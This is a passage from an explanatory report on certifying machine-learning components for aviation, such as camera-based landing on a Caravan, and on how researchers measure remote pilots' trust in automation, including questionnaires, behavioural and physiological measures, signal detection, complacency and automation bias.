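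Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about design faults remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They therefore reject the view of some practitioners that nobody should ask for probabilities of design faults because the numbers tempt people to deceive themselves. They also reject the view of others that, since nobody can demonstrate the billion-hour figure, the authorities were right to certify software without it. A pilot choosing between an automatic landing and a manual one needs at least a rough estimate of how often the system fails.

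Machine learning weakens the evidence from careful development too. The code that runs a neural network is short, and a single picture may execute nearly all of it. The network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, which no engineer can trace to a requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have made learned systems fit the conventional process up to level C in a few applications, such as classifying runway signs, but that the standard methods are insufficient above that level.

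### A simple monitor for a complex function

Engineers can also limit the damage an unreliable component does. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines older aviation designs that might make learned components safe to use. In one, a simple monitor checks the output of a complex function and cuts it off if it looks wrong. The developer builds the monitor to level A, using easily verified technology, while the complex function only has to meet level C.

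On the Caravan, a learned detector might find the runway in the camera image, and a short conventional program might compare the result with the satellite position. If the two differ by more than 20 metres, the program discards the detector's result and the aircraft goes around.

Pairing a detector with a monitor is attractive because two modest claims can replace one enormous claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector makes a dangerous error once per 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these errors. Together they let a dangerous error through once per billion hours. Testers could check the first figure in 300,000 failure-free hours and the second by feeding the monitor 30,000 wrong positions.

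The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the detector's real errors as reliably as it caught the test errors. If the monitor uses a second camera instead of satellite navigation, low sun may blind both cameras. The monitor might then miss one in 100 of the real errors, and the combined rate would be one per 10 million hours, a hundred times worse. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Directly measuring how often the detector and monitor fail together would again take billions of hours.

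Fenn and colleagues also point out that the design protects against wrong answers but assumes that having no answer is less serious. That assumption is reasonable for a Caravan with enough fuel to go around, but not for one that is nearly out of fuel and has nowhere else to land. A simple backup system could take over, but in the basic backup design the complex function must recognise its own failure, and they found little evidence that learned systems can do this reliably.

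A simple check may also miss an error that looks plausible. A position error of 15 metres to one side passes a 20-metre test but could put a wheel off a narrow runway. Developers can make the monitor more complex to catch such errors, but this makes it harder to verify, and they added the monitor because it was easy to verify.

### What EASA asks of learned systems

EASA is writing requirements for the evidence that conventional methods don't supply. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act, in particular its requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the notice concerns AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming (levels 1 and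 2). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

The second document is a concept paper, which gives guidance and prepares for later rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. In early December, EASA still listed the issue as proposed. Developers therefore know roughly what evidence EASA will want, but not the final wording.

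The evidence concerns the data, the trained model and the conditions of use. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA asks how the developer selected and labelled the data and whether they are representative. For the runway detector, representative data would include enough examples of wet runways if the aircraft will land on them.

Generalisation is how well a model performs on inputs it did not see in training. A detector that finds the runway in 99.9% of its training pictures but 97% of new ones has partly learned the peculiarities of the training set. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants developers to put an upper bound on this drop in performance. Robustness is whether the output stays stable when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as when the lens is smeared. The developer has to show this stability throughout the operational design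 domain, which is the set of conditions, including rare combinations, in which the system is designed and approved to work.

Covering the whole domain is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) discusses the suggestion, in the previous issue of the concept paper, to divide the domain into boxes and check whether each contains enough data. If each condition, such as wind or visibility, is split into ten bands, two conditions produce 100 boxes and ten produce 10 billion. Collecting even one picture per box would be infeasible, and some boxes describe weather that rarely occurs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods will satisfy the objectives, so developers must work this out themselves.

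The notice builds on Article 14 of the AI Act to address over-reliance. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reproduces the relevant passage, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A developer could satisfy a weak reading of this requirement with a warning in the manual, but that would do little to keep a remote pilot aware of the bias during her fortieth uneventful landing of the week.

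EASA's list of questions for authorities goes further, covering how the developer has dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and how the operator will detect misuse once the system is in service. EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too little, which the passage in the Act does not cover.

### Proving what a network will do

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region at once, which avoids the need for endless testing. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool that proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. The computation required grows very quickly with the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It puts the practical limit at a few thousand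 neurons, far fewer than vision networks usually have.

A proof also applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993. Engineers might prove that the runway detector's answer stays the same when every pixel becomes up to 2% brighter. That proof would not cover a raindrop on the lens, which changes a few pixels a lot.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked on a method that gives a much stronger guarantee for one kind of task. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X takes its advice from a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions, speeds and other variables. Even a greatly reduced version of the table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore train a small neural network to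 reproduce the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

The solution, called a Safety Net, is to run the finished network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small table of exceptions. In flight, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The complete system gave the same advice as the original table for every entry, but was nearly 1,000 times smaller for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

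By checking every case in the table, the developers get a guarantee that testing alone cannot give. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. It also shows only that the system agrees with the table, so any bad advice in the table remains in the system. The researchers used simplified, open-source versions of the problem, and the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger.

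The method also needs a complete list of correct answers. Engineers computed one for ACAS X, but none exists for a runway detector because nobody can list every picture a camera might take. Safety Nets could therefore help certify collision avoidance while leaving automatic landing by camera about as hard to certify as before.

### A range, a domain and a version

Suppose the Caravan's landing system has made 30,000 approaches without a failure. By the 3/T rule, it fails at most once per 10,000 approaches, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be close to that or a thousand times lower, and the 30,000 approaches are not enough to distinguish between the two. Evidence from development and design may make the lower figures more plausible, but there is no agreed way to convert that evidence into a number.

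The range also depends on the conditions. If 27,000 of the approaches were in calm air and 3,000 in gusts, the bound for gusts alone is one failure per 1,000. If none were on snow, the test gives no useful bound for snow, and the operational design domain should exclude it until there is other evidence.

After an update, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. Engineers can often show that a change to the radio code in conventional software did not affect the landing code, but they usually cannot show the same kind of separation after retraining a network, because any of its responses may have changed. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early learned models remain fixed once trained and that operators use them within a defined operational design domain. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues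 that developers need to monitor systems that continue to change in service, because design-stage checks will no longer describe the system that is flying.

An honest claim about the Caravan might therefore be that version 4.2 fails less than once per 1,000 approaches to dry paved runways in gusts of up to 20 knots, with 95% confidence. Regulators then decide whether that is good enough to allow the flights, and insurers set a premium.

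### Being trustworthy and being able to show it

Researchers disagree about whether such evidence is part of a system's trustworthiness or only a way to assess it. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a part. The paper reviews 128 works and proposes that trustworthiness has two pillars. Ability means that the system dependably does what it is intended to do, and assessability means that the people concerned can evaluate this behaviour and justify their confidence in it.

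Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, distinguishes a system's trustworthiness from its assurance. Tate considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and works with people so that they will actually use it correctly. It is "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use. Developers build this confidence with an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments and evidence tailored to the decision-maker.

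If a landing system never failed but its manufacturer had lost all the test records, Máté and colleagues would call it deficient in trustworthiness, while Tate would call it trustworthy but not assured. Despite this disagreement, both would advise an airline not to buy it yet.

This distinction matters more when people compare systems. If a manufacturer publishes its test data, its aircraft become easier to assess but no safer. A score that combined the two pillars would rise, and a passenger might conclude that the aircraft crashes less often. Tate's separation is clearer for matching trust to trustworthiness, with the width of the range representing the quality of the evidence. The Karlsruhe definition is useful to developers because it emphasizes that hidden quality is of little use to a buyer, and that they can design a system to be easier to assess.

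Laboratory tests of the machine alone are not enough to show that a system meets Tate's third condition. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at this, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however well its software drives the rest of the time. By the same reasoning, the relevant failure rate for the Caravan is that of the aircraft and the remote pilot together.

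Tate also claimed in 2021 that developers would soon have real systems whose use was limited less by how trustworthy they were than by how well people could understand and characterise that trustworthiness. Similarly, early bridge builders often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Later work is consistent with Tate's claim. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, and in 2026, Máté and colleagues still found gaps in the methods for assessing autonomous systems.

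Systems waiting for approval may not be good enough. When a regulator withholds a certificate for lack of evidence, the aircraft may be safe but unproven, or it may have a fault that the missing evidence would have revealed.

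## How trust is measured

Researchers cannot directly observe a remote pilot's trust in a landing system, so they infer it from the pilot's answers, actions or physiological signals. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed thirty ways of doing this. The most common was a questionnaire that researchers wrote for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Results from these questionnaires are hard to compare because each study words its questions differently.

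### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve into one trust score.

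The twelve statements measure different things. "The system is reliable" measures perceived trustworthiness. "I am familiar with the system" measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because a pilot may know a system well but never be willing to use it. None of the statements is about whether she would let the system land her aircraft. They also don't specify conditions, so she has to give one answer for both calm air and gusts.

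Twelve ratings take too long to collect during a landing, so researchers usually wait until the task is over. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, which uses brain signals instead, points out that ratings collected afterward can miss rapid changes in trust, and that memory and knowledge of the outcome can distort them. A remote pilot who nearly took over at 200 feet may report high trust ten minutes later because the landing went well.

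Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on AI systems in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people online and analysed the answers of 1,485 US residents. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system worked well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one gave brown as the colour of the sky.

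Average trust was 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.90 and 4.95, so the questionnaire can detect a large difference. A remote pilot may need to distinguish a system that fails once per 10,000 landings from one that fails once per 1,000, and the study did not test differences that small. The participants also had nothing at stake while they watched.

The researchers then checked whether a single underlying quantity could explain the pattern of answers. One measure of misfit, RMSEA, should be below 0.06. It was 0.157 for a model with one quantity and 0.103 for a model with two, trust and distrust. The second model's RMSEA was still too high, but that model met two other criteria that the first had failed. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and never averaging all twelve answers.

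McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the questionnaire again in four studies. About 900 people read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The researchers also found two factors, but still accept a single score because answers to the twelve statements were closely related. The scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. However, nobody in these studies had to use one, and the researchers acknowledge that people do not always do what they intend.

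The same team produced a short version with three statements, about confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. It is quick enough to use repeatedly, but its scores cannot be compared directly with those of the long version. One group gave a badly performing phone assistant an average of 3.45 on the long version, while another group gave the same assistant an average of 2.66 on the short one. The long version's reversed distrust ratings probably explain part of the gap, since people may find an assistant useless without finding it deceptive. An airline that switched from the long version to the short one between surveys might wrongly think its pilots had lost trust.

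### Whether distrust is just low trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated distrust as the low end of trust because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data, with correlations of about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70, which allows for more people who score high on both or low on both.

Suppose one remote pilot has never seen the landing system and rates every statement 3, because she has little reason for either confidence or suspicion. Her colleague has supervised the system for a year. He trusts it in calm air but is wary of it in gusts, and his ratings average 5.0 on the trust statements and 5.8 on the distrust statements. With the distrust ratings reversed, both pilots get an overall score of 3.8, even though she needs information about the system and he may already know when to use it. Separate scores for trust and distrust would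 show this difference, and so would asking about calm air and gusts separately.

One set of statements is also worded positively and the other negatively. Both teams acknowledge that some people skip over or misread negative statements, which could make one quantity look like two. Scharowski and colleagues respond that trust and distrust were related to different emotions. For example, positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. But their questionnaire about feelings also separated positive words from negative ones, so wording might explain some of that pattern. Reporting two scores is safer while the question is open, because anyone can combine them later.

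Newer questionnaires divide trust in still other ways. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found two dimensions before people used a product and three afterwards. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four, including perceived risk. Its scores were only partly comparable across nationalities, which would matter to an airline with crews from many countries. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found three, one of which is measured by how strongly people agree that they would trust such tools more if they came with clear explanations or sources. Someone who trusts these tools very little could agree strongly, so a high rating shows a wish for explanations but not necessarily trust.

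### Willingness to fly

Passengers seldom know enough about an aircraft to rate its reliability, but they can say whether they would board it. In *Creation of Two Valid Scales*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2020) built a questionnaire to measure this willingness to fly. They asked 242 airline customers for words connected with it and added others from experts and earlier research. Two more groups then judged how relevant each word was, which left seven items.

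To test the result, the researchers described an airliner that would fly on autopilot from take-off to landing. They told some participants that a pilot would monitor it and others that there would be no pilot in the cockpit. The second group was much less willing to fly, by 1.57 standard deviations.

This scale comes closer than the Jian questionnaire to measuring trust as willingness to depend on a system. However, the flights are imaginary, so participants' answers had no consequences for them. The description also gave no accident rate, so no score can be judged too high or too low. Each participant gave almost the same answer to all seven items (the scale's internal consistency was about 0.98 out of 1), which makes the scores stable but is not evidence that people would act on them.

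A version for pilots replaces "flying" with "piloting". The researchers tried it on 482 pilots at a flight school, using a trip in marginal weather with a broken instrument and a delivery flight with unfamiliar avionics. Pilots may give low scores in these cases because they judge the weather well or doubt their own skill, not because they distrust the aircraft.

Survey answers also depend on what researchers ask people to compare. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* describes a survey in which student pilots' willingness to fly near unmanned aircraft did not differ significantly between remotely piloted and fully autonomous ones. A 2022 study of professional pilots found a difference, but it compared aircraft with a pilot aboard to aircraft with a remote monitor. Both results could be right, because pilots could care whether someone is aboard without caring whether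 a person or a computer controls an unmanned aircraft.

### Behaviour

Researchers can record behaviour throughout a flight without interrupting anyone. These recordings measure reliance, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that people with very different attitudes can make the same decision to rely on a system.

| What the pilot does | Usual interpretation | Other possible reasons |
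|---|---|---|
| Follows the system's advice or leaves it in control | Trust | She is too busy to do otherwise, or she had already reached the same decision |
| Checks what it is doing | Distrust | The airline requires the check, or she has nothing else to do |
| Overrides it | Distrust | She wants practice, or she is in a hurry |
| Keeps a hand near the disengage switch | Distrust | A failure at that moment would leave her very little time |

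Some researchers ask participants to decide alone, then show them the system's advice and see whether they change their minds. This excludes cases in which people would have done the same thing without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the advice matches the person's first decision. The method suits a choice between two diversion airports, which a pilot can revise after seeing the advice, but it does not suit landing, because a pilot who has already landed by hand can no longer let the system do it.

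Kohn and colleagues report that researchers who measure trust through reaction times treat both quick acceptance of advice and slow reactions to alarms as signs of trust. A slow reaction may suggest trust because someone who relies heavily on automation may be unprepared to step in, but the evidence for this interpretation is mixed.

Several of these behaviours appeared in flight tests at Ribbit, a Canadian company. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) analysed some 200 hours of data from a two-seat aircraft that could taxi, take off, fly and land automatically. During take-off, the test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. The researchers explain this mainly by the increased risk and workload, which meant the pilot needed more trust to leave the system alone. During taxiing, when the risk was low, pilots sometimes took over because the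 system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked.

Two pilots and three engineers later reviewed the recordings and rated their trust at each moment from 0 to 1, using disengagements and body language as clues. The ratings therefore cannot independently confirm what a hovering hand means, and they may also reflect the crew's knowledge of how each flight ended.

People's trust ratings do not always match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between the two and others in which stated trust differed substantially from use of the system. Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to collect both. With both measures, a researcher can see when a pilot reports high trust but keeps taking over, and ask her why.

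### Signals from the body

Heart rate, sweat, eye movements and brain activity can provide a continuous record that does not depend on what a pilot is willing to admit. Researchers usually assume that someone who trusts a system will be calmer and will look at it less often. But a pilot's heart may beat faster for many reasons besides distrust.

NASA tried such sensors on research pilots in a helicopter that could avoid another aircraft automatically or leave the manoeuvre to the pilot. *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of the level of automation on heart rate or brain activity. Heart rate rose by about 5 beats per minute during encounters that the pilots rated as rough and fell slightly during smooth ones. The study was about workload and attention, and only a couple of pilots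 took part, so it cannot show that heart rate is unrelated to trust. But researchers using heart rate to measure trust on those flights might have mistaken the effect of a rough encounter for distrust.

Kohn and colleagues consider eye tracking the most established of these methods and advise against relying mainly on skin or heart measures until these have been validated further. In the NASA flights, eye tracking worked in only 23 of 64 test runs. One pilot could not wear the tracker with prescription glasses, and movement in the cockpit sometimes disconnected the power cord. Looking at a display more often is usually interpreted as distrust of the automation, but one pilot reported doing so because one of the systems gave no audible alert.

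### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

If a remote pilot averages 5.2 on the seven trust statements, the score does not show whether she trusts the landing system too much, because no rule converts 5.2 into a failure rate. Likewise, the good car's score of 4.10 in the video study might have been too low or too high, since nobody told the participants how often the car crashed.

To judge calibration, researchers need to express trust and trustworthiness on a comparable scale. They could ask a pilot how many of 10,000 autonomous landings she expects to fail and compare her answer with test results. Her answer shows how trustworthy she thinks the system is, but researchers still have to observe her choices to learn what risk she will accept. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little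 effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Tests also give only a range for the failure rate, so they cannot always show whether a pilot's expectation is accurate. If they put the rate below one in 10,000, a pilot who expects one failure per 1,000 is too pessimistic. But the same tests cannot show whether a pilot who expects one per million is right or far too optimistic.

Questionnaires are more useful for studying resolution, because researchers only need to know which conditions the system performs better in. They can then check whether a pilot's trust ratings are higher for those conditions.

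### Appropriate reliance and signal detection

Another approach is to compare people's decisions with what turned out to be correct. Appropriate reliance means relying on a system when it is right and not relying on it when it is wrong. Under this definition, a pilot who sensibly accepted a one-in-a-million risk and was unlucky would count as relying inappropriately, because only the result matters. Such bad luck matters less over many decisions.

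Suppose a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Ana follows nearly everything, while Ben is more selective.

| User | Follows good advice (of 90) | Follows bad advice (of 10) | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88 | 9 | 88 + 1 = 89 |
| Ben | 80 | 2 | 80 + 8 = 88 |
| Someone who follows everything | 90 | 10 | 90 + 0 = 90 |

Ana's total is slightly better than Ben's, and someone who accepted all the advice without thinking would have a better total than either, because the system is usually right. Yet Ben rejected eight of the ten pieces of bad advice, and Ana rejected only one.

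Signal detection theory separates two things that the total combines. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker on the screen will never miss one, but will raise many false alarms. That operator has a lenient criterion, meaning a low threshold for saying yes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell aircraft from flickers, wherever the operator sets the threshold. For advice, a hit is following it when it is right, and a false alarm is following it when it is wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity is

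d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1).

- Ana: z(97.8%) − z(90%) = 2.01 − 1.28 = 0.73
- Ben: z(88.9%) − z(20%) = 1.22 + 0.84 = 2.06

A person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good advice from bad, so Ben is far better at telling them apart than Ana. His advantage matters more when bad advice is dangerous. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as refusing good advice, Ana's errors do 2 + 90 = 92 units of harm and Ben's do 10 + 20 = 30. Ben's errors do less total harm than Ana's once following bad advice is about 15% more harmful than refusing good advice.

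*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. An airline might therefore tell Ana to be more suspicious. If she became strict enough to follow only two of the ten pieces of bad advice, as Ben does, but her sensitivity stayed at 0.73, she would follow only about 41 of the 90 pieces of good advice. To do as well as Ben, she needs to learn to recognise when the system is wrong.

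People often seem to lack this ability. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, none of them from aviation, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4. Ana's figure is not directly comparable, because it includes easy cases in which she would have agreed with the system anyway.

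### When failures are rare

Ben's false-alarm rate is estimated from only ten pieces of bad advice, and a good landing system would give far fewer chances to test him. If the system fails once per 10,000 landings and a remote pilot supervises 2,000 landings a year, she will take 50 years, on average, to see ten failures. Until the system fails, a pilot who would let it crash may behave exactly like one who would intervene in time.

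Estimates of d′ also become unstable. If a test includes one bad landing, the pilot's false-alarm rate is either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite for both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction that adds half a case to the count, which turns these rates into 25% and 75%. A single decision then changes d′ by 1.35, about as much as the difference between Ana and Ben.

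Researchers can add failures to a simulator, but a pilot who encounters one in every twenty landings will soon expect them. She may watch the simulated aircraft far more closely than she would watch a real one after 2,000 uneventful landings. Researchers can instead surprise each pilot with a single failure. If 3 out of 30 pilots let a bad landing continue, researchers can estimate that roughly one pilot in ten might miss such a failure, but they still cannot tell which of the other 27 trust the system too much.

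## How pilots, controllers and remote supervisors come to trust

### Trust and its threshold

A remote pilot has an opinion of a landing system before she first supervises it. She may have used autopilots for years or heard colleagues complain about this system, or she may be a cautious person. Training and every landing she watches then change her opinion.

A pilot with the same opinion of a system may let it taxi to a hangar but take over during a landing in gusts, because the landing calls for more confidence. Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of Ribbit's flight tests, therefore compare trust with a threshold on the same scale of 0 to 1. The pilot leaves the system in control while trust is above the threshold and intervenes when the threshold rises above trust. Greater risk and workload raise the threshold. They use "trust" to mean confidence in the system, and the pilot's willingness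 to depend on the system is determined by whether that confidence exceeds the threshold.

Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, adds a second comparison, between the trust an operator has and the trust the system deserves. Suppose a remote pilot's trust is 0.8 and the threshold for a landing is 0.7, so she lets the aircraft land. If the system deserves only 0.5, she is making a mistake that the first comparison does not reveal. Hou wants software to estimate both quantities during a mission and react when they differ, but researchers have yet to test this design. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) applies a similar idea to ground robots. It argues that trust has to be sufficient for the task at hand, and that the sufficient level keeps changing.

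The outcome of each flight affects the pilot's trust only if she sees it. Suppose several pilots will let a system land only if they believe it succeeds at least 95% of the time (an invented figure). Each treats her starting opinion as a record of imaginary landings and adds the real landings she sees to that record.

| Starting opinion | What happens next | New estimate | Does she use the system now? |
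|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good landings in 10 (90%) | She lands by hand every time | 90% | No |
| 24 in 25 (96%) | 100 good automatic landings | 124 in 125 (99.2%) | Yes |
| 24 in 25 (96%) | The first automatic landing goes badly | 24 in 26 (92.3%) | No |
| 24 in 25 (96%) | 100 good landings, then a bad one | 124 in 126 (98.4%) | Yes |

The first pilot started only six percentage points below the second, but she is in the loop that Lee and See describe, in which people who distrust a system don't use it, and not using it keeps them distrustful. The third pilot stops using the system after a single bad landing, while the fourth has the same experience a hundred landings later and keeps using it.

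Real pilots don't calculate like this, and they also learn from flights they did not see. Colleagues' stories can persuade a sceptic to try a system. News of a failure can reduce trust, as Wang and colleagues note of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Ribbit's flight tests

Ribbit's aircraft could fly with or without a pilot aboard. It collected its 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to the strongest the manufacturer had demonstrated. The two pilots and three engineers who rated their trust based on the recordings also described their thresholds in each phase of flight.

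| Phase | Threshold | Trust and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low, because the aircraft is slow and its movements are simple | Pilots sometimes took over because the system drove too gently for them |
| Take-off | Rises with speed, vibration, wind and the number of things to watch | The pilot's hand stays over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Steady, though perhaps higher for people who expect a lot from autopilots | Trust slowly grows as the system flies more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
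| Landing | The highest, because the task is difficult and the aircraft moves around more | The pilot is again ready to take over |

In one set of flights, the test pilots' trust did not match the evidence about the system's ability. Engineers needed the aircraft to rock back and forth at increasing speed so that they could measure how it responds to its controls. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the system flew it, although they knew that the system had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeling of being in control and the stress of the roller-coaster motion outweighed that knowledge.

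This is weak evidence for the threshold model. The crew could see from the recordings when the pilot had disengaged the system, and anyone who draws the trust and threshold curves knowing this will naturally make them cross at that moment. A proper test would record trust and threshold before the pilot acts, then check whether they predict the action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flights were not designed for research on trust and that their approach cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions.

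The tests suggest one way remote supervisors may differ from pilots on board. Much of what raised the crew's threshold was physical, such as acceleration, vibration and a sudden drop of the nose after lift-off. A remote pilot feels none of this, so she may be less likely to interrupt a sound take-off because of a harmless lurch, but also slower to notice a dangerous one. Ribbit operated the aircraft from the ground, but Wang and colleagues do not compare remote and onboard supervision.

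### Why people stop watching

In laboratory experiments, researchers can arrange failures in advance and check how people respond. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For one group the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, while for the other it switched between the two every ten minutes.

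After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse than the other group. They caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the other group caught 82%. When monitoring was the only task, people did well with either kind of routine.

Some people in the group with constant reliability worked with a routine that performed consistently poorly, so a good record is not the only reason people stop checking. They may also stop because nothing seems to change. A landing system with a steady record is therefore hard to monitor well, especially if the remote pilot has other aircraft to look after.

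These results seem to conflict with the claim that workload raises the threshold, because busier people in the simulation intervened less. The two findings may concern different kinds of work. Ribbit's test pilots were busy watching the system, whereas the participants in the simulation were busy with other tasks. If that explains the difference, pilots are more ready to take over when supervising the system keeps them busy, and less ready when other tasks do.

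In 2000 the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks cannot watch one gauge all the time, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. The objection applies more to the word "complacency" than to the practical warning, because an undetected failure is just as dangerous when the supervisor had good reasons for looking elsewhere.

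Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They concluded that the effect occurs in experts as well as beginners when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conventional automation.

### Following a false warning

Automation bias occurs when people let an automatic cue replace their own search for information. It can lead them to miss a problem because no alert appeared (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission).

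For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, which used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though they had been reminded while preparing for the flights that five other indicators would help them recognise a real fire.

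Responding quickly to a fire warning is sensible, but checking the other indicators would have taken little time, and on a questionnaire afterwards the pilots did not regard the message alone as enough. Aviation Today also offers an explanation other than excessive faith in computers. A pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own grasp of the situation before he suspects the machine. His low trust in himself would then have the same result as too much trust in the machine.

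Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. People may sincerely reconstruct a flight so that their actions make sense, which is another reason to be cautious about Ribbit's ratings. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their decisions, but this did not significantly reduce errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

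In a follow-up study in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and others found that crews of two made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone. The problem also occurs with newer systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links excessive reliance on AI and autonomous systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Those are individual cases, so they cannot show whether people follow bad advice more often when it comes from AI than when it comes from an ordinary alarm.

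### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers distinguish two corresponding habits. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is continuing other work while it is silent.

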